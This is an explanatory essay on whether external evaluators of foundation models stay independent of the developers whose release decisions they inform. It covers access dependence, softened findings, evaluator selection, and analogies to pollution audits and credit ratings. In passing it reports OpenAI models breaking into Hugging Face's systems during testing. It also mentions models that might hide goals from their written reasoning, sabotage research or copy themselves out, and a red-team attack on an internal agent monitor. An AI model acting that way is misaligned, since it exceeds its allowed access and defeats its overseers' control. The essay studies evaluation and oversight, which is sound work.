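# Independence of external auditors from developers' release decisions for foundation models

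## Who tests foundation models and who decides on their release

A foundation model is a large AI model, trained on broad data, that people can adapt to many uses. The models behind ChatGPT and Claude are examples. The company that trains the model, called its developer, also makes the release decision, which is whether to make the model available to the public, only to selected customers, or only to the company's own staff.

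Before deciding whether to release a foundation model, developers test it for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems, and for unintended behaviour. Many let outside organisations test as well. These external evaluators can supply expertise that the developer lacks, and the public has more reason to believe them than to believe a company reporting on its own product. But an evaluator usually needs permission from the company whose model it examines. That company often has a say in what the evaluator may publish, and it decides what to do about the results.

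### One model from training to system card

In a system card, a developer describes a new model and reports the tests on it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, dated 7 April, covers most of the process of testing that model and deciding on its release.

Anthropic saved copies of the model, which it calls snapshots, at various points during training. Some versions, known as "helpful only", had no safeguards. An outside evaluator can start testing on an unfinished snapshot. OpenAI allowed something like this with GPT-4o, whose outside testers worked on successive snapshots from early March 2024, about ten weeks before launch. The March date comes from *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, which miclchen compiled from public statements with an AI model's help and then spot-checked.

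Early signs in training suggested that the model would be very capable, and Anthropic worried that it might damage internal systems when staff used it. So for the first time the company held a 24-hour review of the model's alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) before widespread internal use. The model passed, and staff got an early version on 24 February. Anthropic describes this review as internal. An outsider could have joined it or observed the weeks of internal use that followed, and would probably have learned more from those weeks. *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, an analysis from the Institute for Security and Technology, highlights Anthropic's acknowledgement that the most concerning behaviour emerged only in that later period.

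Before the card appeared, Anthropic gave the model to several external groups, including government organisations, to look for risks from cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and loss of human control. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do on their own, tested a pre-release snapshot on an unpublished machine-learning problem. The model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. METR also noted that the model judged poorly which ideas were good and drew overconfident conclusions.

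Anthropic then included these results in its overall risk assessment and made the release decision. Because the model could find and exploit unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers, the company gave it only to a few partners for defensive work instead of releasing it generally. Anthropic noted in a footnote that its safety policy had not required this restriction. An internal safety committee may take part in such a decision, but an external evaluator can do so only if the developer or a law gives it a role.

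Publication can also affect auditors' independence, because much of what outsiders find reaches the public through a document that the developer writes. On 8 April Anthropic corrected the card's account of work by Eleos AI Research, an outside group that had assessed the model's welfare, to match the latest version of that group's report. Anthropic also wrote a separate risk report on the model, with some passages redacted. In that report, it committed to showing the redacted text to some external reviewers and asking them whether the redactions were appropriate.

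### Why release is no longer one event

Anthropic's staff had been using versions of Mythos Preview for six weeks when its system card was published, and the model had still not been launched publicly. Other models can be in internal use for months before launch. Testing that only has to be finished by launch day may therefore miss much of the period in which something can go wrong.

METR had made this argument more than a year earlier. Testing before sale suits cars and toys, where the danger falls mainly on the buyer, but METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists dangers that arise before release. Thieves may steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, and use them without any safeguards. Employees may misuse the model in secret. A model that pursues goals nobody gave it might sabotage research or copy itself out of the company's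 computers, possibly during training. Training is also harder to undo than a launch, because withdrawing a public service stops customers from misusing the model but leaves the weights open to theft. METR considers pre-release tests probably necessary, but it wanted developers to test earlier as well, at a minimum before widespread internal use.

In July 2026, during safety testing, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) cites the breach as evidence that some of the riskiest behaviour can emerge during pre-release testing itself. According to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), outsiders until recently often got only the final version of a model, shortly before public release, and tests at that stage could not have caught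 the incident. Apollo Research had an interest in saying so, since it was then working to become an embedded evaluator, one whose staff work inside the developer. Its point about timing still holds, because a test at the end of development comes too late to catch an accident that happens earlier.

One option is to test a model whenever its risk changes. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), suggests testing when a model overtakes the previous best during training, when a developer adds tools such as web search after release, and when outside researchers find new ways to get more out of existing models. The developer would then make several release decisions instead of one, and an evaluator could have a role in each.

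### Who the outsiders are

External testers include the nonprofits METR and Transluce and the company Apollo Research. METR began as ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and became a separate organisation in December 2023. SecureBio, which specialises in biological risk, tested two early versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 over eight days in April 2026. Consultancies have started testing models more recently, and Anthropic's evaluators now include Accenture.

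Governments have their own testers, chiefly AISI in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the United States. A state body can draw on national security expertise and information that a private group would struggle to get, but it may find it hard to hire and keep enough specialists or to move at the industry's speed. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) gives these difficulties as reasons for leaving most of the work to private auditors, while public authorities set minimum standards and punish negligence. Its many authors include staff of METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which could expect to do some of that private work. The paper does not, however, consider a purely private system adequate.

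### Evaluation, red teaming and audit

These terms differ in meaning, and "evaluation" is the broadest. Brundage and colleagues use it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI models or of the organisations that run them. An evaluator may report how many problems out of a hundred a model solved and leave others to judge whether that result is acceptable.

Red teaming means testing a model by attacking it. At AISI, experts in a field spend time trying to get dangerous help from the model. Some follow the fixed steps of a scenario, such as a particular crime. Others start from an open goal like "make a lot of money" and see how far the model gets. The method examines a narrow range of behavior in depth, and the institute usually runs each scenario only once. Red teaming can prove that a safeguard can fail, but it gives much weaker evidence that a safeguard works.

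Brundage and colleagues define an audit as a systematic examination in which a qualified party looks at an organisation's activities, records and technology to assure others that its statements are accurate or that it meets a standard. For a frontier developer, the auditor would also need deep access to information that the company does not publish. They wrote that no auditing met this full definition as of December 2025, although they counted METR's review of an Anthropic risk report that autumn among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance.

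The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include the leading developers, describes three uses for outside assessors: checking the developer's own tests, running different tests, and providing expertise or extra staff. In the third role, the assessor is close to a contractor, and the public gains little independent assurance. The Forum also holds that outside assessment complements internal processes without replacing them, and that developers bring assessors in at the times and depths most likely to produce useful results, so in its account the developer controls the timing.

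Evaluators have often described their role more modestly than others have. AISI considers the science too young for its tests to certify any system as safe. METR went further in 2024, after people had begun to call it an auditor. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* stated that METR had not meant to claim to have audited anything or to provide meaningful oversight. Its work on GPT-4 and Claude in 2023 had been an informal pilot, or a research collaboration. Non-disclosure agreements covered all of it, so METR had no right to share its findings outside the companies, and nobody had formally agreed that the findings would affect deployment. METR also had too little access for a proper evaluation, because its team could not fine-tune GPT-4 (train it further for a specific task) and never had the final version that OpenAI released. OpenAI had disclosed those two limits in its system card, but a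 reader who saw only that an outside group had tested GPT-4 could easily have been more reassured than METR intended.

### From informal pilots to embedded staff

By 2024, critics were complaining that developers hardly used external evaluators before launch. Public information suggested that METR had had no special access since the first half of 2023, although many people in AI safety assumed it routinely saw new models. Google DeepMind had given the British institute only minimal access to a model. Anthropic explained that its work with METR had required a good deal of scientific and engineering support. The critics accepted that deep access might require such support but did not see why ordinary access would.

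METR's own record supports the complaint. Its page *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists one model report from March 2023, on GPT-4 and Claude, and no other until August 2024. The second report covered GPT-4o, which by then had been on the market for almost three months.

Testing became more frequent in 2025, when METR published six reports in partnership with OpenAI or Anthropic and three on Chinese models without any company's involvement. METR often had little time. It did most of its work on Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a single week, though it had access to GPT-5 four weeks before release. In October it took a new approach and reviewed Anthropic's written case about the risk of sabotage by Anthropic's models. Anthropic gave METR unredacted internal documents, answered its questions in writing and let it interview key employees, so METR could examine the company's reasoning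 as well as the model.

When Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field at the end of 2025, most evaluators still had only the access that ordinary users had. Contracts were confidential and written case by case. Participation was voluntary, and evaluators depended on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for money. Two months later, the British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 before its launch, by miclchen's count. Apollo Research gave no formal assessment of the model because the necessary experiments would have taken too long to develop.

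Programmes to embed external evaluators at developers followed in autumn 2026. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun to give a METR team access like an employee's. In November, OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, judged the terms weaker than OpenAI's chief executive had pledged.

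### The parts of independence

An evaluator's independence from a developer depends on who appoints it, who pays it, who controls what it can see and what it may publish, and who decides on release after the evaluation. An evaluator can be independent in some of these respects but not in others.

METR's work at Anthropic shows that an auditor can be unpaid and still depend on the developer in other ways. METR takes no payment for its assessments, though companies give it access and free use of their models. Anthropic chose to give METR access and determines what METR's staff can see. The two share control over publication. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic could remove non-public information, and METR could disclose that the company had done so. But Anthropic itself decides whether to release its models.

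Under the definition in Anthropic's October announcement, independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Read strictly, the operational condition is hard to meet for any evaluator that needs the developer's systems to do its work.

*Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades auditors on a scale of what it calls principal independence, meaning who controls the auditor, whereas professional codes treat independence as a yes-or-no matter. The paper focuses on audits of AI agents, systems that use tools and act with little supervision, but its scale carries over to foundation models. The examples on the right apply the scale to those models.

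| Grade | Who controls the auditor | Example for a foundation model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Those under review assess themselves | The team that built the model tests it |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A safety team under the same executives |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the auditee engages and pays | A consultancy on contract to the developer |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | A firm that a regulator sends in |

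METR fits none of these rows well. It ranks above grade 2 because it takes no fees, but below grade 3 because no third party appointed it to examine Anthropic and it has no enforceable right of entry. The scale combines appointment, payment and access into a single grade, and it leaves out publication and the release decision.

There are two further scales. The first grades how far the auditor and auditee rely on the same components, since an auditor that uses the developer's own model to check the developer's work will tend to miss what that model misses. The second grades the evidence by who could have altered it unnoticed, from a system's self-reports up to records attested by secure hardware. The overall grade is the lowest of the three. An auditor appointed by a regulator still gets a zero if it runs the auditee's model on the auditee's unverified logs.

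Ghanem and Al-Bander also calculate that, with the best grades for components and evidence, an outside firm paid by the auditee would find and report on average 83.7% of the faults that the auditee missed, compared with 93.0% for an auditor appointed by a regulator. The whole difference comes from the assumption that the firm paid by the auditee is less likely to report what it finds. They chose the figure for that likelihood and did not measure it.

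## How dependence on access can soften unfavourable findings

External evaluators need a developer's cooperation to examine unreleased models or internal records. METR's *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control* lists fifteen evaluation reports, twelve of which METR wrote in partnership with a developer. Without that cooperation, METR could still have tested most of the models, but only after release and with less information.

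Access of this kind is valuable, and the developer can renew it, narrow it or let it lapse. An evaluator that expects a harsh report to hurt its chances of renewal has a reason to write a milder one. This can happen without any threat from the developer, and even if the developer does not mind criticism, as long as the evaluator thinks it does.

*Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, warns that evaluators that depend on continuing business from AI companies may give favourable assessments to stay on good terms with them. An evaluator that charges nothing faces a similar pressure because it could lose access.

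Rules about pay only partly deal with this. *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits Apollo Research to refusing work if its pay depends on the outcome. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, goes a little further and rules out any "payment or other reward" that depends on the findings. Renewed access could count as such a reward. But a developer that drops a critical evaluator can give another reason or none, so it would be hard to show that the findings were the cause.

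### A worked illustration

A simple model shows when an evaluator would gain from softening a report despite the risk of exposure. It is only illustrative, since nobody has measured its quantities. Suppose an evaluator has an unfavourable finding, meaning one that weakens the developer's case for release or contradicts its public claims. The evaluator can report it candidly or soften it until the report as a whole reads as favourable. Let V be the value of future access, pf the chance of renewal after a favourable report, and pu the chance after an unfavourable one. Let q be the chance that someone exposes the softening, and C the resulting damage to the evaluator's reputation.

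A candid report then has an expected value of pu × V, and a softened one has an expected value of pf × V − q × C. Candour pays better when

q × C > (pf − pu) × V.

An evaluator might value future access at V = 100 and the damage from being exposed for softening a finding at C = 200. If the probability of keeping access is pf = 0.9 after a favourable report and pu = 0.6 after an unfavourable one, softening raises the expected value of access by 0.3 × 100 = 30. The evaluator gains by softening if the chance of exposure is 0.1, because the expected damage is 20. At 0.2 the expected damage rises to 40, which makes candour the better choice. The break-even chance of exposure is 0.15.

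| Situation | Expected value of a candid report | Expected value of a softened report |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of exposure 0.1 | 60 | 70 |
| Chance of exposure 0.2 | 60 | 50 |
| Chance of exposure 0.1, renewal guaranteed | 100 | 80 |

If the developer has to renew access whatever the evaluator writes, pu equals pf. Softening then gains nothing and the pressure disappears.

Both renewal figures are the evaluator's own estimates. If it wrongly estimated its chance of renewal after criticism at 0.3, it would expect to gain 60 by softening, and softening would be in its financial interest unless the chance of exposure exceeded 0.3. A developer that welcomes criticism may therefore still get soft reports if its evaluators don't believe that it does. Also, pu may be higher than pf, because a company that wants a credible endorsement may prefer an evaluator with a record of criticising its hosts.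 The formula leaves out that some evaluators would report candidly at a loss because they think it right.

### Softening a report without lying

Some kinds of softening are much easier to detect than others. An evaluator that invents a test score risks being caught, because the developer's staff may notice and other researchers can repeat the test once the model is public. If the evaluator never runs a test, there is no result to check. An evaluator under pressure is therefore more likely to favour the developer, perhaps without noticing, in choices it has to make anyway, such as which tests to run, than to invent results.

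Scope is one such choice. An evaluator with a few weeks and a small team cannot examine every risk, so it can always defend spending its time on a question the developer is happy to have answered. It can also accept the developer's list of topics without asking for others.

An evaluator's effort also affects its findings, because a test of what a model can do establishes only a minimum. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) discusses Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4 often made clear errors on tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. METR thought the model might well complete hour-long software tasks reliably if someone built expensive enough software around it, such as a system that ran the model 1,000 times and took a vote. METR did not think this would make the model a sabotage risk. Still, an evaluator that stopped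 after a few low-effort attempts would make the model look weaker without reporting any incorrect numbers.

Dependence on access can also soften how a reviewer words its findings. In the same review, METR graded its objections as minor, significant or critical. A significant issue cast real doubt on one of Anthropic's claims but left the main conclusion standing, while a critical one would probably have changed that conclusion. METR rated as significant its concern that Opus 4 could pursue its own goals without ever mentioning them in its written reasoning. There is no sign that METR lowered this rating to please Anthropic, but the boundary between the two grades is a matter of judgement, and readers cannot tell whether a reviewer that didn't depend on Anthropic for access would have drawn it elsewhere.

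An evaluator can also choose when to send a result. A worrying result sent after launch comes too late to affect the release decision. If the evaluator sends it early and in private, the developer can fix the problem before the public hears of it, which is often the best outcome for safety. An earlier draft of METR's review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, and the final version listed 9 and 3. METR explained that Anthropic had addressed many of its objections by revising the risk report. In one case, Anthropic had first told METR that training had put negligible pressure on the model's written reasoning. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the pressure might not have been negligible, and changed parts of the report. A more hostile relationship might never have produced that correction. But outsiders cannot tell from the final text whether an objection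 disappeared because the developer answered it or because the evaluator dropped it to avoid conflict.

Access also brings explicit restrictions on speech. Under the confidentiality policy that METR (2026) described in February, staff who comment on AI companies must rely only on public information. They may make specific points, such as that a company's safety policy lacks a component METR recommends. Outside official communications, they should avoid sweeping statements, such as that no company can yet do a certain task. The policy even treats confirming that METR lacks access to something as a possible accidental disclosure, because a listener could infer what METR does have. METR adopted these rules to prevent leaks, and developers would be unlikely to share secrets without similar protections. But the rules mean that people with inside knowledge of a developer may speak less freely about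 it than outsiders who know far less.

### Choosing lenient evaluators

Findings can become softer overall even if no evaluator softens their own. Evaluators honestly differ in their methods and in how much evidence they need before calling something dangerous. If developers keep inviting back the evaluators whose conclusions they like, lenient evaluators will end up doing most of the evaluations.

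At the renewal rates in the illustration, lenient evaluators could soon outnumber strict ones. Suppose the field starts with ten strict evaluators, who always reach unfavourable conclusions, and ten lenient ones, who always reach favourable ones. In each round, developers renew each lenient evaluator's access with probability 0.9 and each strict evaluator's with probability 0.6, and nobody who loses access regains it. After three rounds, about seven lenient evaluators and two strict ones remain on average, so the lenient ones make up roughly three-quarters of the field. A higher chance of exposing softened findings would not prevent this, because all twenty evaluators report their conclusions sincerely.

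Brundage and colleagues want standard terms of engagement partly to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. In its letter, the AI Evaluator Forum asks each company to embed several organisations and to let them publish where their conclusions differ. This would make it harder for a developer to rely on one favourable opinion, though a developer that picks every member of the group can still pick lenient ones.

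Developers could also choose strict evaluators, if they want credibility more than favourable findings. Anthropic gave METR much wider access in October 2026, a year after METR had published its disagreements with the company's sabotage report. That counts against the idea that any criticism ends a relationship, but it is a mild test because METR had agreed with the report's main conclusion that the risk was low.

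### Friends and future employers

An evaluator's staff may fear losing social ties as well as access. SE Gyges (2026) made the fullest case about social ties in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, and answered the title's question with a flat no. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had just proposed that developers embed outside evaluators such as METR, and had compared the arrangement to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks.

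Part of the evidence came from METR's own disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges thought this disclosure understated the problem and applied the standard for accountants. An accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would normally count as conflicted, and similar ties between the managers of the two firms would also matter, because managers control the accountant's career. Gyges thought that, by this standard, METR would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic.

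Gyges also objected to METR's finances. Companies give METR free use of their models, which Gyges valued in the millions of dollars. METR had also received ten million dollars from a programme at the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Coefficient Giving, whose main funders are investors in Anthropic, had funded that programme. Gyges suspected an understanding that the money would end up at METR, but conceded that this was impossible to prove. Gyges also complained that METR has only about 35 employees to watch a company of thousands, and that Anthropic can remove them whenever it likes.

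METR's published rules address some of this. They bar donations from employees of frontier developers and commit METR to disclosing in its reports any conflict of interest that it has not been able to remove. These rules deal with money better than with friendship. Suppose, in the earlier illustration, that an unfavourable report also loses the evaluator 15 in strained friendships. The evaluator then does better by softening the report even when the chance of exposure is 0.2, because the expected loss from softening is 40 and the loss it avoids is 45. Guaranteed access would remove 30 of that 45, leaving the 15 from strained friendships.

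Gyges shows that METR has ties that other professions would treat as disqualifying, but not that those ties changed a finding. Accountants bar close personal relationships without requiring such proof, and a body that the public is supposed to trust as it trusts a bank supervisor should expect the same rule, though METR has described its own role more modestly.

Evaluators may also hope to work for the companies they assess. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) describes a hypothetical evaluator who receives a lucrative job offer from a company while assessing it. He fears that anything less than a glowing report will lose him both the job and the next invitation, so he writes a favourable one and takes the job. The essay criticises AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard for independent evaluations, whose employment question covers only whether staff work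 for the developer or a direct competitor at the time of the evaluation.

A real case similar to the invented one occurred during METR's assessment of Anthropic in autumn 2026, when one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR disclosed the talks, yet the correct answer to the AEF-1 question was still "No". Bak-Coleman notes that the journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months. A similar rule would also cover people who have recently left a developer, but job offers would need a separate question.

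### Reputation as a counterweight

An evaluator has little to offer except its credibility, so the risk to its reputation can deter it from softening findings. METR, for example, is funded mainly by donations, and its donors have no use for an evaluator that flatters the developers who give it access. If the reputational loss in the illustration were 400 instead of 200, softening would no longer be worthwhile at an exposure chance of 0.1, because the expected loss would be 40 against a gain of 30. But reputation deters softening only where people have some chance of finding out, so it protects much better against a false score than against a test that the evaluator quietly decided not to run.

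One METR review suggests that an auditor can publish unfavourable findings even when it depends on the developer for access. In October 2026, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) judged in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that Anthropic's report fell far short of what would be needed to rule out misalignment with confidence. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because of the models' limited abilities and less because of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic could veto the review or redact any part of it, but according to METR, the company redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change.

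Two days later METR published critical results about another host, OpenAI. According to METR's *Updates* page, one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and had found several new weaknesses.

METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) in November. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. The timing was awkward for Anthropic, which was planning what could be the largest stock market debut in history for later that month (Chan and Huamani, *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, Associated Press, 2026). METR published its wider assessment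 of the company on the same day as the review, although Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

These publications show that an evaluator with inside access can report findings its host would dislike. In its 2025 review and in both of these 2026 reviews of Anthropic's risk reports, METR accepted the company's overall conclusion that the risk was low but criticised the reasoning or the evidence behind it. METR may have been right to accept that conclusion each time, but nobody has yet seen how a developer responds when an evaluator with this much access announces that a model is too dangerous to release.

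### The reward for alarming findings

Evaluators also have reasons to make their results sound worse. Leicht argues in *The AI Eval Political Economy* that the press and social media reward findings about new and frightening things a model can do. Precise measurements of how often a model misbehaves attract less interest, because a headline works almost as well with a rate of 1% as with 50%. This gives evaluators a reason to look for dramatic abilities and neglect measuring how likely a model is to use them.

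Developers can also benefit from unfavourable findings. Evidence that a model could plan a deception or help with a cyberattack is also evidence that the model is clever. Leicht thinks companies have skilfully allowed and promoted somewhat scary results by choosing whom to give access and what to feature in system cards. The Associated Press story on METR's November assessment opened with METR's estimate that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. A regulator could see that as a warning, while someone thinking of buying Anthropic's shares could see it as a reason to buy.

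Raising alarm can also help an evaluator grow. flyingpenguin's *LLM Falling Down, Falling Down*, a hostile blog post about METR's work on GPT-5.6 Sol, singles out METR's remark that proper validation requires deep access to a company's internal systems. The post accuses METR of presenting an old, well-understood problem as new and invisible from outside, which helps to justify wider access and a permanent role for the evaluator. METR does have an interest in wider access, but an evaluator that honestly found its access too shallow would have made the same remark.

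The two pressures affect different kinds of finding, so they do not simply cancel out. A developer may be glad to hear that its model is dangerously capable, but it has much less to gain from hearing that its safeguards have gaps, its monitoring misses things or its risk report is poorly argued. An evaluator that wanted both publicity and continued access could exaggerate what the model can do while understating weaknesses in the company's precautions, and readers might mistake its alarming tone for independence.

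Leicht also raises a longer-term problem. Evaluators rarely recommend for or against release, so a model with worrying results is released anyway, and usually nothing terrible follows. Leicht argues that if the results showed serious danger, evaluators should have called for the release to stop. If they showed only where the technology was heading, then in Leicht's view they were presented too dramatically, which gives sceptics a reason to dismiss the next warning. Leicht proposes that someone, not necessarily the evaluator, turn results into clear recommendations and state whether a finding concerns the present model or future ones.

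### How much direct evidence there is

There appears to be no publicly documented case of an external evaluator softening a finding about a foundation model to protect its access. Thurnherr and colleagues reason from incentives, and Bak-Coleman uses a hypothetical evaluator who gives in. The documented facts concern opportunity and motive: a developer's right to veto a review, an evaluator's talks about a job, and friendships between evaluators and developers.

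Some evaluators' statements provide direct evidence against softening. METR stated in 2025 that Anthropic's review before publication had not changed METR's conclusions or tone. Jurkovic and colleagues reported that Anthropic's comments in 2026 had led only to small changes in wording and some improvements in method. These statements deserve weight because Anthropic's staff could have contradicted a false one. But they come from the evaluators whose independence is in question, and they describe only what happened once a draft existed, so they cannot show whether an evaluator held something back before it started writing.

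The lack of a proven case is only weak evidence that softening does not happen, because softening would be hard to prove. Brundage and colleagues observe that outsiders can rarely tell from public information whether someone softened or withheld negative findings. Early drafts usually stay private. If developers stop inviting strict evaluators, there is no softened report to find.

Proving that dependence on access softens findings would require a second, independent measurement of the same thing. Researchers in the Indian state of Gujarat had audited factories measured again and found that the pollution auditors had understated emissions. For foundation models, the nearest equivalent would be to give two evaluators the same access to the same unreleased model, with only one depending on the developer for future access, and compare their reports.

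## Who chooses and pays the evaluator

The researchers who measured Gujarat's factories a second time had also randomly assigned about half of them to new rules, under which a factory no longer chose or paid its own auditor. The random assignment makes the trial the strongest available evidence on whether such a change makes auditors more truthful.

### The Gujarat trial

Gujarat required many of its polluting plants to commission an environmental audit every year. Each plant chose and paid a private auditor, who measured the plant's pollution and reported the readings to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants within this system.

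The researchers left 240 plants under the old rules and changed several rules at once for the other 233. They randomly assigned auditors to these 233 plants. The auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, high enough to cover the cost of measuring properly. An independent technical agency later repeated the readings at a random sample of plants, a procedure known as back-checking. In the second year, an auditor's pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks.

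Under the old rules, auditors reported many plants as just below the legal limit. For airborne particles such as soot, they reported that only 7% of plants were over the limit, when the true figure was 59%. The new rules made auditors 80% less likely to report falsely that a reading met the standard. Some auditors worked under both sets of rules at the same time and reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the improvement did not come from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

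The plants also cut their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average (about a fifth of the typical spread between plants), and the dirtiest plants cut the most. The pollution limit had stayed the same, and the only change was that plants could no longer buy a clean report.

The trial's main changes were introduced together, so its results don't show how much each one contributed. A company that paid its auditors' fees into a central pool but still chose the auditors could not count on the same result.

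### What carries over to foundation models

The auditor's incentive is the closest parallel between plant audits and model evaluations. A plant could drop an auditor who reported a violation, much as a developer can decline to invite an evaluator back. With random assignment, the evaluator in the earlier illustration of softened reports would have the same chance of future work whether its report was favourable or unfavourable.

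Measurement is harder to transfer from pollution audits to model evaluations. A second team can repeat a pollution reading with the same kind of instrument and compare it with a legal limit, but no instrument measures the risk that a model will sabotage its developer's research, and experts do not agree on how much of that risk would be too much. Back-checks could still work for part of an evaluation. A chimney's emissions change from day to day, but a developer can preserve an exact snapshot of a model, so a second team could rerun a random sample of the evaluator's tests and compare the scores. Rerunning tests could not establish whether METR was right to grade an objection as significant instead of critical. Paying evaluators more when they agree with the back-checkers on such questions would mainly teach them to guess what the back-checkers think.

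Gujarat also had hundreds of plants and enough auditors for a lottery. Only a few companies train the most capable models, and for some risks only a few organisations can test them. Excluding those with a conflict of interest might leave only two to draw from. The law required the plants to accept an audit, whereas a developer could leave a voluntary scheme if it disliked the auditor it was assigned.

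The size of the effect may not carry over either. Gujarat's auditors were reporting false numbers on a large scale, often for fees too low to cover honest measurement. AI evaluators probably report fewer outright falsehoods, so there is less false reporting to eliminate. Back-checking their reported scores also would not reveal whether they had chosen tests that favor the developer.

### Credit ratings before and after a change of payer

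A credit rating is closer to an AI evaluation than a pollution reading is, because it is a judgement about whether a borrower will fail to repay. Rating agencies used to sell their ratings to investors. In the 1970s they began to charge the companies that issue the bonds, as most still do. Moody's made the change in 1970 and Standard & Poor's (S&P) in 1974, so for a few years both agencies rated the same bonds, with issuers paying Moody's and investors paying S&P.

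*Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared S&P's and Moody's ratings before and after S&P began charging issuers. When issuers already paid Moody's but investors still paid S&P, S&P rated bonds lower than Moody's did. Once issuers paid S&P too, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. S&P raised its ratings only where the conflict of interest was greater, for bonds that promised larger fees or had weaker credit. The study was not a randomised trial, and the higher ratings might have been more accurate, but better information would not obviously produce that pattern.

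When the company under review chooses the reviewer, more competition does not necessarily improve the reviews. Becker and Milbourn (2011), in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found that as Fitch, a third credit rating agency that issuers also pay, gained market share, the two older agencies' ratings went up and became worse at predicting default. By contrast, Xia (2014), in *Can Investor-Paid Credit Rating Agencies Improve the Information Quality of Issuer-Paid Rating Agencies?*, found that S&P's ratings of a company became more informative after Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, started to cover it.

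If AI evaluation works similarly, a developer gains little credibility by hiring a second paid consultancy and more by also giving access to an evaluator funded by a different source. Anthropic now has both a paid evaluator, Accenture, and one that takes no fee, METR. Comparing their findings would be most useful if both examined the same question and published separately.

### The rules for financial auditors

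Companies choose and pay the accountants who audit their books, and regulators have tried to make that arrangement safer without abolishing it. The main American rules come from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the energy company Enron collapsed. In 2000, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services.

The Act bans audit firms from selling certain other services, such as bookkeeping, to the companies they audit. The partner in charge of an audit must give up that role after five years. A committee of independent directors appoints the auditor and sets its pay, which takes the choice away from the executives whose figures the auditor checks. The Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect audit firms, and a compulsory levy, mostly on listed companies, pays for the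 board.

There is fairly good evidence that inspection leads auditors to report more problems, even when the client still pays them. *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compares auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States, some of them based in countries that refused to let the PCAOB inspect their audit firms. Auditors the PCAOB could inspect warned more often that a client might not survive, and more often reported serious weaknesses in clients' financial controls.

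Rotating audit partners seems to help for a similar reason. *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?* (Lennox, Wu and Zhang, 2014) found that auditors in China corrected more of their clients' figures in a departing partner's last year and in the successor's first. A partner who knows a colleague will soon read the files has a reason to correct any errors in them.

Support for the limits on other services is weaker. In *Do Non-Audit Service Fees Impair Auditor Independence?*, DeFond, Raghunandan and Subramanyam (2002) found no sign that auditors with larger fees from other services were less willing to warn that a client might fail. They thought auditors' fear of lawsuits and reputational damage outweighed the fees. AI evaluators also have reputations to lose, but nobody has much experience of suing one over a misleading report, so the finding about accountants may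 be too reassuring.

### Who pays AI evaluators now

Transluce takes no payment for the six-week pilot at OpenAI that it announced in November 2026. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, OpenAI covers computing costs and provides devices and a temporary workspace. OpenAI has more influence over who does the work, because it must approve the Transluce staff before they start and may screen them for security, confidentiality or conflicts of interest. A company about to show outsiders its unreleased models can reasonably ask for that, but it would also let the company turn away a known critic on one of those grounds. An evaluator could guard against this by publishing how many of its staff the company rejected and why.

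Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but they have not settled the details. Transluce will therefore write its first report while it still needs OpenAI's agreement for the fuller assessment.

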